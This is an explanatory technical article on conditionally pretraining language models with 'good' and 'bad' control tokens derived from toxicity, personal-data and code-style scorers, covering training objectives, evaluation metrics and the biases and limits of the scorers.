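# Conditional pretraining of language models on human-preference signals and control tokens

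## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the idea of labelling text

Conditional pretraining trains a language model on text labelled with how acceptable it is. A program called the scorer first rates each piece of training text for a property people care about, such as civility or the absence of private data. Developers then insert a label that states the rating. The model learns from both acceptable and unacceptable text, each with its label, and whoever uses the model later puts the label for acceptable text in front of the request. Two more familiar methods are to correct a model after it has learned from unsorted text and to delete the bad text before training starts.

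### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the tokens before it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the standard arithmetic. The probability of a text x made of n tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the sum of −log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>&lt;i</sub>) over the dataset. A token adds almost nothing to this sum if the model gave it a probability near 1, and more as that probability falls. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. For a question about the capital of Australia, a well-trained model puts most of the probability on Canberra and a little on Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling will occasionally produce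 a wrong answer even though the right one has the highest probability.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Developers often run the last part of pretraining on selected data, a phase called midtraining. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to answer questions or decline them. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset, and it usually teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, divides fine-tuning into supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward).

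Pretraining uses far more tokens than fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists token counts for two open models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining (including training on long documents) and 45 billion in all later stages. SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion tokens respectively. Fine-tuning therefore made up about 0.7% of the tokens for Olmo 3 and 0.3% for SmolLM3. The SmolLM3 fine-tuning figure counts unique tokens, so including repeated passes would raise its share somewhat.

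### What imitation brings along

The pretraining penalty doesn't depend on whether a text is worth imitating, so an insult counts as much as a recipe of the same length. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the starting point for most later work on the method, lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code as undesirable content in the training data. Models sometimes reproduce passages of this data word for word, which is a privacy problem when a passage contains someone's email address or social security number.

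A language model given a badly written program tends to continue it badly, even if the user wanted good code. This is correct prediction, because sloppy code mostly follows sloppy code in the training data. A more accurate predictor would have the same fault, perhaps to a greater degree.

Even a small share of unwanted text in the training data can matter. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic toxicity detector over the training corpus of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. "Toxic" here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The detector classed 4.3% of the documents as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums when it gathered the pages. In an open replica of the corpus, it classed 2.1% as toxic. GPT-2 also produced toxic text from an empty prompt. In batches of 100 texts generated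 this way, the most toxic text scored 0.65 on average, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic.

Fine-tuning is the usual remedy, but a small amount of late training may hide what pretraining taught without removing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) take the strong view that safety added after pretraining is brittle.

### The same two sentences, with and without labels

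Suppose the training text contains two replies from a repair forum:

- "Check that the fuse sits firmly in its holder."
- "Check the fuse, you useless moron."

In standard pretraining, the model receives both texts with no labels added. People write both kinds on repair forums, so the model must assign some probability to the insult whenever a question about fuses comes up.

In conditional training, the scorer first rates the two sentences. A control token meaning "good" then goes before the polite reply, and one meaning "bad" goes before the rude one. Each token is a new item in the model's vocabulary, with no previous meaning. The model still has to predict the insult, and still learns whatever the rude reply teaches about fuses, but the insult appears only after the "bad" token. At inference, when someone uses the finished model, the software puts the "good" token where the answer should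 begin, and the model continues in the way that text marked "good" did in training.

Korbak and colleagues did this with models of 124 million parameters, labelling every sentence (or every line, for code), and the rate of unwanted output fell by up to a factor of ten. Such a large drop was not obvious beforehand, because the control token is only one token of context among many, an abusive prompt makes abusive output more likely, and the model can still write insults, having been trained on text that contains them.

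### Where the idea came from

Labels of this kind were in use before they were applied to safety. Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce Research built CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, to give users more control over style and subject. They trained it on 140 gigabytes of text and began each sequence with a control code naming its source, so that the model learned the probability of a text given its code. The codes took no extra work to produce because the source of each text was already recorded, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider under the code for horror stories, and wrote a positive customer review under the code for reviews.

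Most of CTRL's codes named a domain and implied no judgement about quality, but review ratings came closer to such a judgement. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which used CTRL for comparison, prompted it for positive or negative text by adding a high or low rating to the reviews code. This requested text with a given score, but the score rated the product under review rather than the quality of the prose.

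Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) continued the line of work from CTRL in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out of the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. Their aim was efficiency, and a 1.6-billion-parameter model matched standard pretraining with 33% less data. As a by-product, the addresses could steer the model. With Wikipedia's address in front, its output was several times less likely to be toxic than that of a standard model with no address. The training used no toxicity scores, so the address evidently served as a rough substitute for them.

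The other precursor comes from reinforcement learning, where the task is to choose actions that collect reward. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) turned that task into next-token prediction. It represented each recording of past behavior, good or bad, as a repeating sequence of the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken, and trained a model to predict the action. To get good behavior, the operator specifies a high total reward at the start, and the model predicts the kind of action that went with such rewards in the recordings. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from that total, and the model predicts the next action.

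Chen and colleagues showed the appeal of conditioning on return with a toy problem. The model had to find the shortest path through a network, losing one point for every step that didn't reach the goal. Its training data contained only random walks, so a model that merely imitated the data would have produced random walks too. Conditioned on the highest possible return at each step, the model still produced optimal paths.

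On harder tasks the results were more mixed. On the Atari game Breakout, where 100 is a professional player's score, the model scored 267.5 with reward labels and the same network scored 138.9 without them. On Qbert the labels made little difference (15.4 with them, 17.3 without). Chen and colleagues also compared their method with imitating only the best part of the data, which is a form of filtering. On one simulated walking task, imitating the best quarter of the data scored 80.9 and the labelled model scored 74.0. On a hopping task, the labelled model scored slightly higher than imitation of any slice they tried. Labelling had the practical advantage that nobody needed to know in advance which slice to keep.

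Korbak and colleagues draw the parallel to their own method, with the "good" token in place of the high reward, but the parallel is not exact. A game's score is part of the game, whereas a sentence's score is a classifier's estimate. A reward is also a number that operators can set too high, and according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) they generally start from a target above the theoretical maximum, which is impossible with a label that has only two values.

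### Measuring toxicity, and an early disappointment

Whether labels reduce toxic output depends on how one counts it. Many studies use the test set that Gehman and colleagues released under the name RealToxicityPrompts. It contains 100,000 sentence openings from web text, about 22,000 of them toxic in themselves. The model under test writes 25 short continuations of each opening, and a scorer gives each continuation a toxicity between 0 and 1. Write s<sub>jk</sub> for the score of continuation k of prompt j, and N for the number of prompts. The two measures are then

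$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{k\le 25}s_{jk}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{j:\max_{k\le 25}s_{jk}\ge 0.5\Big\}$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 reaches the toxicity threshold. Both depend on the worst continuation for each prompt, so they can be high even when toxic output is rare. GPT-2 has a toxicity probability of 0.48 on harmless prompts, a value that a model would reach with only 2.6% of its continuations toxic if every prompt carried the same risk.

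Gehman and colleagues were also among the first to try using labels to reduce toxicity. They further trained the already pretrained GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents, each starting with a token that marked it as toxic or nontoxic. When they tested the model, they put the "nontoxic" token before every prompt. For comparison, they further trained another copy of GPT-2 by the same amount on unlabelled text with very little toxicity.

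| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 with toxicity tokens | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 trained further on clean text | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The tokens barely helped, but the experiment's design put them at a disadvantage, so the result is weak evidence about labels in general. The clean text came from the least toxic 2% of the corpus, while the labelled documents were a random sample. If about 2% of that sample was toxic, as in the corpus as a whole, the "nontoxic" token preceded about 147,000 of the 150,000 documents and carried almost no information. Each token also covered an entire document, and the tokens were added only after pretraining. Three years later, Korbak and colleagues changed both how much text each token covered and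 when the tokens were added.

The scores came from Perspective API, a toxicity detector run by Google's Jigsaw unit. On a sample of 100 machine-written texts, the detector agreed with Gehman and colleagues' judgement 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to compare models but too coarse to measure small differences between them. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the detector's last day of service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call Perspective API the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and document how heavily researchers came to depend on this one proprietary tool.

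### Attack success rate

Toxicity scores suit models that continue text, but for models that answer requests, the more common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with. Maini and colleagues apply it to both base and fine-tuned models and report a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. They combined tagging harmful text with filtering, rewritten web pages and dialogues that demonstrate refusal, so the fall can't be attributed to tagging alone.

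A model's measured compliance with harmful requests depends on the prompts and on what counts as compliance. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tests Google's open Gemma models with prompts that an automated search repeatedly refines. For the first Gemma, the attack success rate is 21.3% if only harmful answers count, and 59.4% if anything short of a refusal counts. With the unrefined prompts, the rate is 5.2%. Attack success rates are therefore useful for comparing two models in the same test, but of very little use for comparing results across papers that use different prompts and judges.

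Researchers can use these measures to find out how much less unwanted output a conditionally pretrained model produces when a user requests the good kind, how much the labels reduce capability and helpfulness, and whether the reduction in unwanted output lasts after further training.

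## How the training text is scored

Korbak and colleagues state the scoring rule formally. They write a document as a sequence of segments x<sup>1</sup>, x<sup>2</sup> and so on, each a sentence or a line of code. A reward function R gives each segment a number, higher for more acceptable text, and a threshold t turns the number into a label c:

$$c^i=\begin{cases}\text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i)\ge t\\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

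For each finished model they report a misalignment score, the average of −R over samples of the model's output, so lower is better.

### Toxicity, personal data and code style

For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify, an open-source classifier with 124 million parameters trained on online comments rated by people. R is minus the probability that the text is toxic. Because Detoxify's training examples were short, the researchers split each document into sentences and scored each sentence separately.

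Scrubadub, a program that counts private details, scores the text for personal data. It matches fixed patterns to find items such as email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and dates of birth. A named-entity recogniser, a small model that picks out proper names, adds the names of people, places and organisations. The score R is minus the number of items found per character, and the threshold is zero, so one item is enough to make a sentence bad. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" reveals nothing private, but it would count as bad if the recogniser caught either of its two place names.

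For Python code, the scorer was pycodestyle, which checks a program against the language's official style guide, PEP8. Each line's score R is minus its number of violations per character, and the threshold is again zero. Whether a line breaks the guide can depend on the lines before it, so the same line may be good in one file and bad in another.

The toxicity threshold was surprisingly strict. The appendix lists it as 0.00056, but R is never positive, so this is presumably a cut-off on the probability of toxicity. On that reading, a sentence counted as bad if Detoxify put its probability of being toxic above about 1 in 1,800. The "good" token then marked only text that Detoxify rated as almost certainly non-toxic, and the "bad" class probably included many sentences that no reader would object to. Korbak and colleagues chose the value by training models with several thresholds and comparing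 the results.

### Longer segments

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) scored much longer passages, samples of 2,000 tokens, with Perspective API, the detector used for the RealToxicityPrompts measures. They split documents into samples before scoring because a score for a whole document may not apply to each of its parts. Averaging the scores of the parts did not give an accurate score for the whole document.

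They also used two thresholds, labeling samples toxic at 0.5 or above and nontoxic below 0.1, and left the 61% in between unlabeled. Leaving out the middle makes sense because, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a Perspective score is a probability. Text with a score of 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than text with 0.5, but not necessarily more offensive.

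Scoring short segments locates bad text more precisely. If one reply in a long forum thread is abusive, a sentence-level scorer can mark that reply alone, whereas a 2,000-token sample gets a single score. Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity is concentrated even within sentences. When they split web sentences in half and scored each half separately, the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). But short segments lose context. A sentence containing a slur can be identical whether it is quoted in a court report or shouted at a neighbour.

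### How much web text counts as toxic

In Prabhumoye and colleagues' corpus of 339 billion tokens from 15 datasets, 73.6% of samples scored below 0.2 for toxicity and 4.14% scored 0.5 or more. The second figure is close to the 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training data. The toxic share was 18% in BookCorpus2, a collection of books, and 11% in a collection of stories from the web, but under 1% in Wikipedia and in code from GitHub. Fiction may explain the high figures, since characters in novels insult and threaten each other.

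Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, used an automatic detector to score C4 for toxicity. C4 is a large corpus of web pages that had already been filtered to remove pages containing blocklisted words. Only 0.6% of the documents reached 0.5, but about 15% scored above 0.2, 43% above 0.1 and 78% above 0.05. The share of text counted as toxic therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and a developer who wants very clean text has to mark down a great deal of ordinary writing.

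### A safety scale from 0 to 5

Maini and colleagues replaced toxicity, a narrow idea of harm, with a graded scale of general safety. A text scores 0 if it suits every audience, including children. It scores 1 for mild profanity such as "damn", 2 for minor personal insults or casual medical advice, and 3 for stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content or moderate violence. It scores 4 for slurs, extremist beliefs or detailed advice that could lead to harm, and 5 for violent threats, instructions for illegal acts or the disclosure of someone's private data. If several scores apply, the text gets the highest one.

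They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score a subset of web pages on this scale, with a short reason for each score, and used its scores as the reference. They did not plan to run that model on the whole training corpus, so they tested two cheaper scorers against it. The first was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, which received the same written instructions. The second was gte-base, an embedding model (a model that turns a text into a list of numbers) with 137 million parameters and a classification layer on top. Each page's final score was the higher of the scores from these two models.

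The table gives results on text that Maini and colleagues held back for testing. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that a scorer catches, where "unsafe" means a reference score of at least 1 or at least 3. The F1 score combines recall with the share of a scorer's ratings that are right, and is averaged over the six points of the scale. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Scorer | Recall, 1 or higher | Recall, 3 or higher | F1 |
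|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3.1% | 9.3% | – |
| Llama Guard | 10.4% | 26.5% | – |
| gte-base | 77.5% | 68.2% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89.4% | 52.3% | 0.35 |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 95.4% | 74.8% | 0.36 |

Taking the higher score can't reduce recall, because a text counts as unsafe if either scorer flags it. But it also accumulates the false alarms of both scorers, and the combination has a lower F1 than gte-base alone. Maini and colleagues accepted this because they mainly wanted to keep unsafe text out of the portion they treated as safe. The combined scorer still missed about a quarter of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had rated 3 or higher, and such misses limit what any training method can gain from the scores.

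The two older tools missed most of the more serious cases. The profanity checker, which had been used to clean an earlier public corpus called the Pile, caught fewer than one in ten. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught about one in four. The comparison is somewhat unfair because neither tool was built for a scale on which "damn" counts as slightly unsafe, but that doesn't explain their poor results on texts rated 3 or higher.

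Language models also make odd scoring mistakes. Llama 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", apparently because the writer joked that the sun is a glowing ball sending radiation at people. A small Qwen model gave Christmas worksheets for kindergartens a 3 for "illegal activity". Maini and colleagues used neither model for their final scores, but the combination they chose also gave a lot of harmless text harm scores that were too high.

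### Why these preferences are proxies

Preference tuning usually starts with people choosing the better of two answers, but nobody compared pieces of training text in the studies described here. For toxicity, researchers took a classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments and applied it to books, news and code documentation. For personal data and code style, programmers wrote the scoring rules. For the safety scale, researchers wrote the criteria, GPT-4o-mini applied them, and smaller models then approximated its scores. The recall figures above therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini and don't reflect its errors.

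The scores don't always match what people prefer. Users want code that works, but the code score measures whether it follows a style guide. `x=5` works but breaks the guide because it lacks spaces around the equals sign, while a neatly formatted function that returns the wrong answer passes. Similarly, the safety scale gives 2 points to a brief, indirect mention of political or religious beliefs, which many people would not consider unsafe.

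These limitations are not a reason to reject labelling, but the results need to be read with the scorer in mind. A model that produces fewer style violations has learned to format code, but it has not necessarily learned to write better code. Prabhumoye and colleagues note that their method works with any classifier, which will matter once Perspective API closes.

### Text by and about minorities

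The best-documented fault of toxicity scorers is that they tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority or uses its dialect. Gehman and colleagues give the sentence "I'm a gay man" and text in African-American English as examples. This happens partly because group names appear more often in the abusive comments in the training data than in the other comments, so a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the name itself as a sign of abuse.

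This bias carries over to language models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested detoxified models on prompts with different dialects and group names, using automatic measures and human raters. Detoxification made the models worse at handling language used by marginalised groups, which Xu and colleagues traced to accidental correlations in the toxicity datasets. Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern when they filtered C4 by Perspective score and trained a model on what remained. Prediction error rose on all text, but it rose more for text about women than about men, and more for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English. Before filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African-American English.

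The scorer can also create an apparent difference. Welbl and colleagues prompted a standard model and one trained on strongly filtered text with tweets in both dialects, and had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect.

| Model and measure | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, toxicity probability by Perspective API | 0.72 | 0.59 |
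| Standard, average human toxicity rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered, toxicity probability by Perspective API | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Filtered, average human toxicity rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The automatic and human figures measure different things, so only the comparison between the two columns matters. Perspective API measured clearly more toxicity after African-American English prompts, but the human raters found no difference larger than the margin of error.

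These two studies looked at filtering and ways of steering a finished model, and neither tested labels added during pretraining. Labeling keeps the misjudged text in the training data, so the model can still learn the dialect. But it learns the dialect as "bad" text, so it should produce less of it when a user asks for "good" text. A strict threshold probably makes this worse. Suppose a group name raises a sentence's toxicity probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the label unchanged, but the threshold Korbak and colleagues used would change it from good to bad. However, they used the version of Detoxify trained on data that Jigsaw assembled to reduce unintended bias, which should help somewhat.

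### Disagreement with human raters

People often disagree about what is toxic. Welbl and colleagues had at least three of their 49 raters judge each text and measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Earlier studies report similar levels. A scorer can't match human judgement much more closely than people match each other, at least on disputed cases such as sarcasm and angry political speech.

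Scorers are also more accurate on human writing than on model output. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents, Perspective API's labels matched theirs 88% of the time, a higher rate than for text written by GPT-2. Its scores correlated with their judgements at 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 text. Perspective API was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, so both kinds of text fall outside its original use. Cutting text short can also cause errors, since a word cut off after its first three letters may look like a swear word.

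Perspective API and human raters disagree more as models become less toxic. When strongly detoxified models produced continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, human raters judged most of them non-toxic. For one such model, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Once the plainly abusive output is gone, many of the remaining high scores are the scorer's mistakes, and lowering the scores further may only teach a model to avoid certain words.

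### Harms that a sentence score misses

Some harms become visible only across several sentences or many samples. If a model nearly always makes the engineer a man and the nurse a woman, the pattern is a stereotype even though each sentence can be harmless. Welbl and colleagues note that the definition of toxicity leaves out biases like this, which appear only across many samples. Dangerous instructions can likewise consist of steps that each look ordinary. Scoring longer passages, as the safety scale does, improves the chance of catching the instructions but not the stereotype.

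The three scorers that Korbak and colleagues used also don't check whether statements are true. A false medical claim would receive the "good" token if it were polite and well punctuated. Checking a claim requires knowledge of the world that a 124-million-parameter classifier of rude comments lacks, so falsehoods are much harder to score than the faults they chose.

### Testing a model with the scorer that trained it

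Korbak and colleagues rated their models' output with the same programs that had labelled the training text, and Prabhumoye and colleagues did the same with Perspective API. This makes the test partly circular. If Detoxify misses a veiled insult, the insult gets the "good" token in training, the model learns to produce such insults when given that token, and Detoxify misses them again in the test. Harmless mentions of gay people can also trigger false alarms, so a model that stops mentioning them gets a better score without becoming more civil.

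Prabhumoye and colleagues defend the practice by citing earlier work in which Perspective scores and human ratings had a correlation of 0.97. That supports broad comparisons, but Gehman and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.65 on individual GPT-2 texts. Human ratings from Welbl and colleagues suggest how both figures can be right. Averaged over each model, human and automatic toxicity scores rose and fell together, including for models trained on text that Perspective API had filtered, but high scores on individual texts were often wrong. Circular testing therefore probably exaggerates a method's gains but is unlikely to account for all of them.

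One precaution is to test the model with a different classifier from the one that scored its training text. When Welbl and colleagues filtered a model's output, they chose the continuations with one classifier and measured the result with another, Perspective API. The toxicity probability on harmless prompts still fell from 0.44 to 0.05. However, both classifiers were trained on online comments rated for toxicity, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Maini and colleagues measured attack success with a classifier from HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, that checks whether a model carried out a specific harmful task. Overlap between the training and test scorers is therefore less of a concern for their safety results than for the results from 2023.

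### What scoring costs

Scoring every sentence of a pretraining corpus sounds expensive. Korbak and colleagues reply that it costs little compared with pretraining itself, because the scorer can be much smaller than the language model and developers can compress it further. They give no measured figure, but a rough one is easy to work out. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. If the scorer and the language model each process every token once, then

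$$\frac{\text{cost of scoring}}{\text{cost of training}}\approx\frac{\text{parameters of the scorer}}{3\times\text{parameters of the language model}}$$

In the toxicity experiment of Korbak and colleagues, the scorer and the language model each had 124 million parameters, so scoring would have added about a third to the training compute. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model of Maini and colleagues, gte-base adds about 3%. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer, however, is four times the size of the language model, and by this estimate it uses about 1.4 times as much compute as one pass of training, not counting the written instructions that accompany each text. The same scorer would add only about 3% for a language model with 70 billion parameters. The reply about compute therefore holds for large models, but for small models only if the scorer is also small. Developers can also reuse the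 scores for every later model trained on the same text.

Developers can save more computation by running a simpler test first. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for open models, combines a blocklist of terms with a classifier based on ModernBERT, a compact text model. The blocklist alone is the stricter filter, so the classifier must release documents that the blocklist caught by mistake, and it needs to process only the documents the blocklist flagged. In the last phase of pretraining, the combination removed 4.96% of the documents. This approach depends on the blocklist, because a harmful document that contains none of the listed terms never reaches the classifier.

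## Training objectives that use the scores

A training objective is the formula that training tries to maximize. Korbak and colleagues compared the standard pretraining objective with five objectives that use each segment's score. The five differ mainly in how they treat a segment with a low score. Depending on the objective, training skips the whole document, labels the segment, pushes the model away from it or gives it less weight.

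In the formulas below, π(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x, and x<sup>&lt;i</sup> stands for the segments before segment i. As before, R is the score and t is the threshold.

### Standard pretraining and filtering

Standard pretraining maximises the log-probability of every document:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{standard}}(x)=\log\pi(x)=\sum_i\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})$$

This is the first section's sum over tokens, with the sign reversed and the tokens grouped into segments. It doesn't include the score R.

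Filtering uses the same formula for some documents and zero for the rest:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{filter}}(x)=\begin{cases}\log\pi(x) & \text{if the average of } R(x^i) \text{ over the document} > t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A document that contributes zero to the training objective has no effect on the model, so Korbak and colleagues discarded such documents. They kept the total number of training tokens fixed by training on the remaining documents several times.

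The average can be very sensitive to a single sentence. For toxicity, the appendix lists a filtering threshold of 0.00078, presumably a limit on the average probability of toxicity. One sentence with a probability of 0.9 would then exclude any document shorter than about 1,150 sentences, even if every other sentence scored zero.

### Conditional training

Conditional training keeps every document and inserts a control token c<sup>i</sup> before each segment:

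$$\mathcal L_{\text{cond}}(x)=\log\pi(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots)=\sum_i\Big[\log\pi(c^i\mid\text{past})+\log\pi(x^i\mid c^i,\text{past})\Big]$$

Here "past" means all earlier labels and segments. The formula is the same as in standard pretraining, but the text contains extra tokens. Bad segments count as much as good ones.

The second term trains the model to predict the kind of text that follows each label. As a side effect, the first term trains it to predict the label itself. In the middle of an angry forum thread, the model will predict that the "bad" token comes next. At inference, the software overrides that prediction by supplying the "good" token.

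### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training imitates good segments as usual and pushes the model away from bad ones:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{unl}}(x)=\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t}\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\;\sum_j\log\big(1-\pi(x^i_j\mid\text{past})\big)$$

x<sup>i</sup><sub>j</sub> is token j of segment i, and α sets the strength of the push. For each token in a bad segment, training raises the combined probability of all the other tokens in the vocabulary. If the model gave the token a probability of 0.9, the inner term is log 0.1, or about −2.3. At a probability of 0.01 it is only about −0.01. The penalty is therefore large only where the model was likely to write the unwanted token.

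The weakness of this objective is that it penalizes every token in a bad segment. In "Check the fuse, you useless moron", the penalty applies to "Check", "the" and "fuse" as well as to the insult. If many ordinary sentences fall below a strict threshold, training will push the model away from a lot of ordinary language.

### Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

The last two objectives come from reinforcement learning and use the score itself instead of a threshold. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution by a weight that grows with its score:

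$$\mathcal L_{\text{RWR}}(x)=\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta}\,\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})$$

The constant β controls how much the score matters. Suppose the rude reply about the fuse scores −0.9 and the polite one scores 0. With β = 1, the rude reply gets a weight of about 0.41 and the polite one gets 1, so the model still imitates the insult, but less strongly. With β = 0.1, the rude reply's weight falls to about 0.0001, which practically removes it from training. With a very large β, all weights approach 1 and the objective becomes standard pretraining.

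Advantage-weighted regression replaces the score in the weight by the difference between the score and what the text so far led the model to expect:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AWR}}(x)=\alpha\sum_i\sum_j e^{A(x^i_j)/\beta}\log\pi(x^i_j\mid\text{past})-(1-\alpha)\sum_i\sum_j\big[V(x^i_j)-R(x^i)\big]^2$$

$$A(x^i_j)=R(x^i)-V(x^i_j)$$

V is a running forecast of the segment's score, made by a small extra layer on top of the language model. The second sum trains this forecast, and α now balances the two sums. The difference A is called the advantage.

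In an abusive thread with a forecast of −0.8, again with β = 1, a polite reply scores above the forecast and gets a weight of about 2.2, while a rude reply gets 0.90. In a friendly thread with a forecast near zero, a polite reply gets about 1 and a rude reply about 0.41. The polite reply counts for more than twice as much in the abusive thread as in the friendly one.

But in both threads the polite reply weighs about 2.5 times as much as the rude one. Within a given context, only this ratio affects the probabilities a fully trained model learns, because they must add up to 1. So if the forecast depends only on earlier text, subtracting it changes how much each context counts in training, but the ideal end result is the same as for reward weighting with the same β.

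### What the "good" label asks for

It may seem odd to train a model on text it should never write. The justification is that conditional training has a well-defined target. Write P for the frequencies in the labelled training text, and suppose there is unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. For a label c, training maximises the average of log π(x | c) over texts with that label. The amount by which a model falls short of the best possible average is

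$$\sum_x P(x\mid c)\,\log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{\pi(x\mid c)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only when π(x | c) equals P(x | c) for every text. The ideal model therefore reproduces the distribution of text with that label. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)\,P(x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

P(x) is how common the text x is in the training data, and P(good | x) is the probability that the scorer approves it. P(good) is the share of all text that the scorer approves. It is the same for every x and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula also holds for continuations of a given prompt when every probability is conditioned on that prompt.

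In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) interprets conditional pretraining as Bayesian inference. Web text is the prior, the label is evidence about what people prefer, and the model learns the posterior. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual way of tuning a finished model with a learned reward. Korbak describes it as Bayesian inference too, with the pretrained model conditioned on the reward model as its ideal result.

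With a fixed scorer and threshold, each text either passes or fails, so P(good | x) is 1 or 0. The target distribution is then the original with the failing texts removed and the probability of every other text multiplied by 1/P(good). If one passing text was twice as common as another in the training data, it is still twice as common in the target distribution.

By the same reasoning, the ideal model under reward-weighted regression gives each text a probability proportional to P(x)·e<sup>R(x)/β</sup>. Bad text therefore becomes rarer by a factor that depends on β, but never disappears.

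### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 4% of the continuations of some prompt are toxic. The scorer catches 80% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 continuations, the labels then divide as follows:

| | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Clean | 9,120 | 480 | 9,600 |
| All | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

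A model that imitates the data perfectly and gets the "good" token will write toxic text 80 times in 9,200, or 0.87% of the time, entirely because the scorer mislabeled some toxic text as "good". With the "bad" token, the same model will write toxic text only 40% of the time.

Reward weighting does worse. If every toxic continuation scores −0.9, every clean one scores 0, and β is 1, then the 400 toxic continuations count as about 163, and the toxic share falls from 4% to about 1.7%. This assumes the scorer makes no mistakes. With the error rates in the table, the share falls only to about 2.2%. When scores lie between −1 and 0, a β of 1 can't give any text a weight below 0.37.

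The effect of the "good" token is easier to see in odds, the ratio of toxic to clean text:

$$\frac{P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{good})}=\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{toxic})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{clean})}$$

In the example, the token multiplies the odds of toxic text by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. This factor is the same after any prompt if the scorer's error rates stay the same. After a hostile prompt for which 40% of continuations are toxic, a model asked for "good" text would still produce toxic text about 12% of the time.

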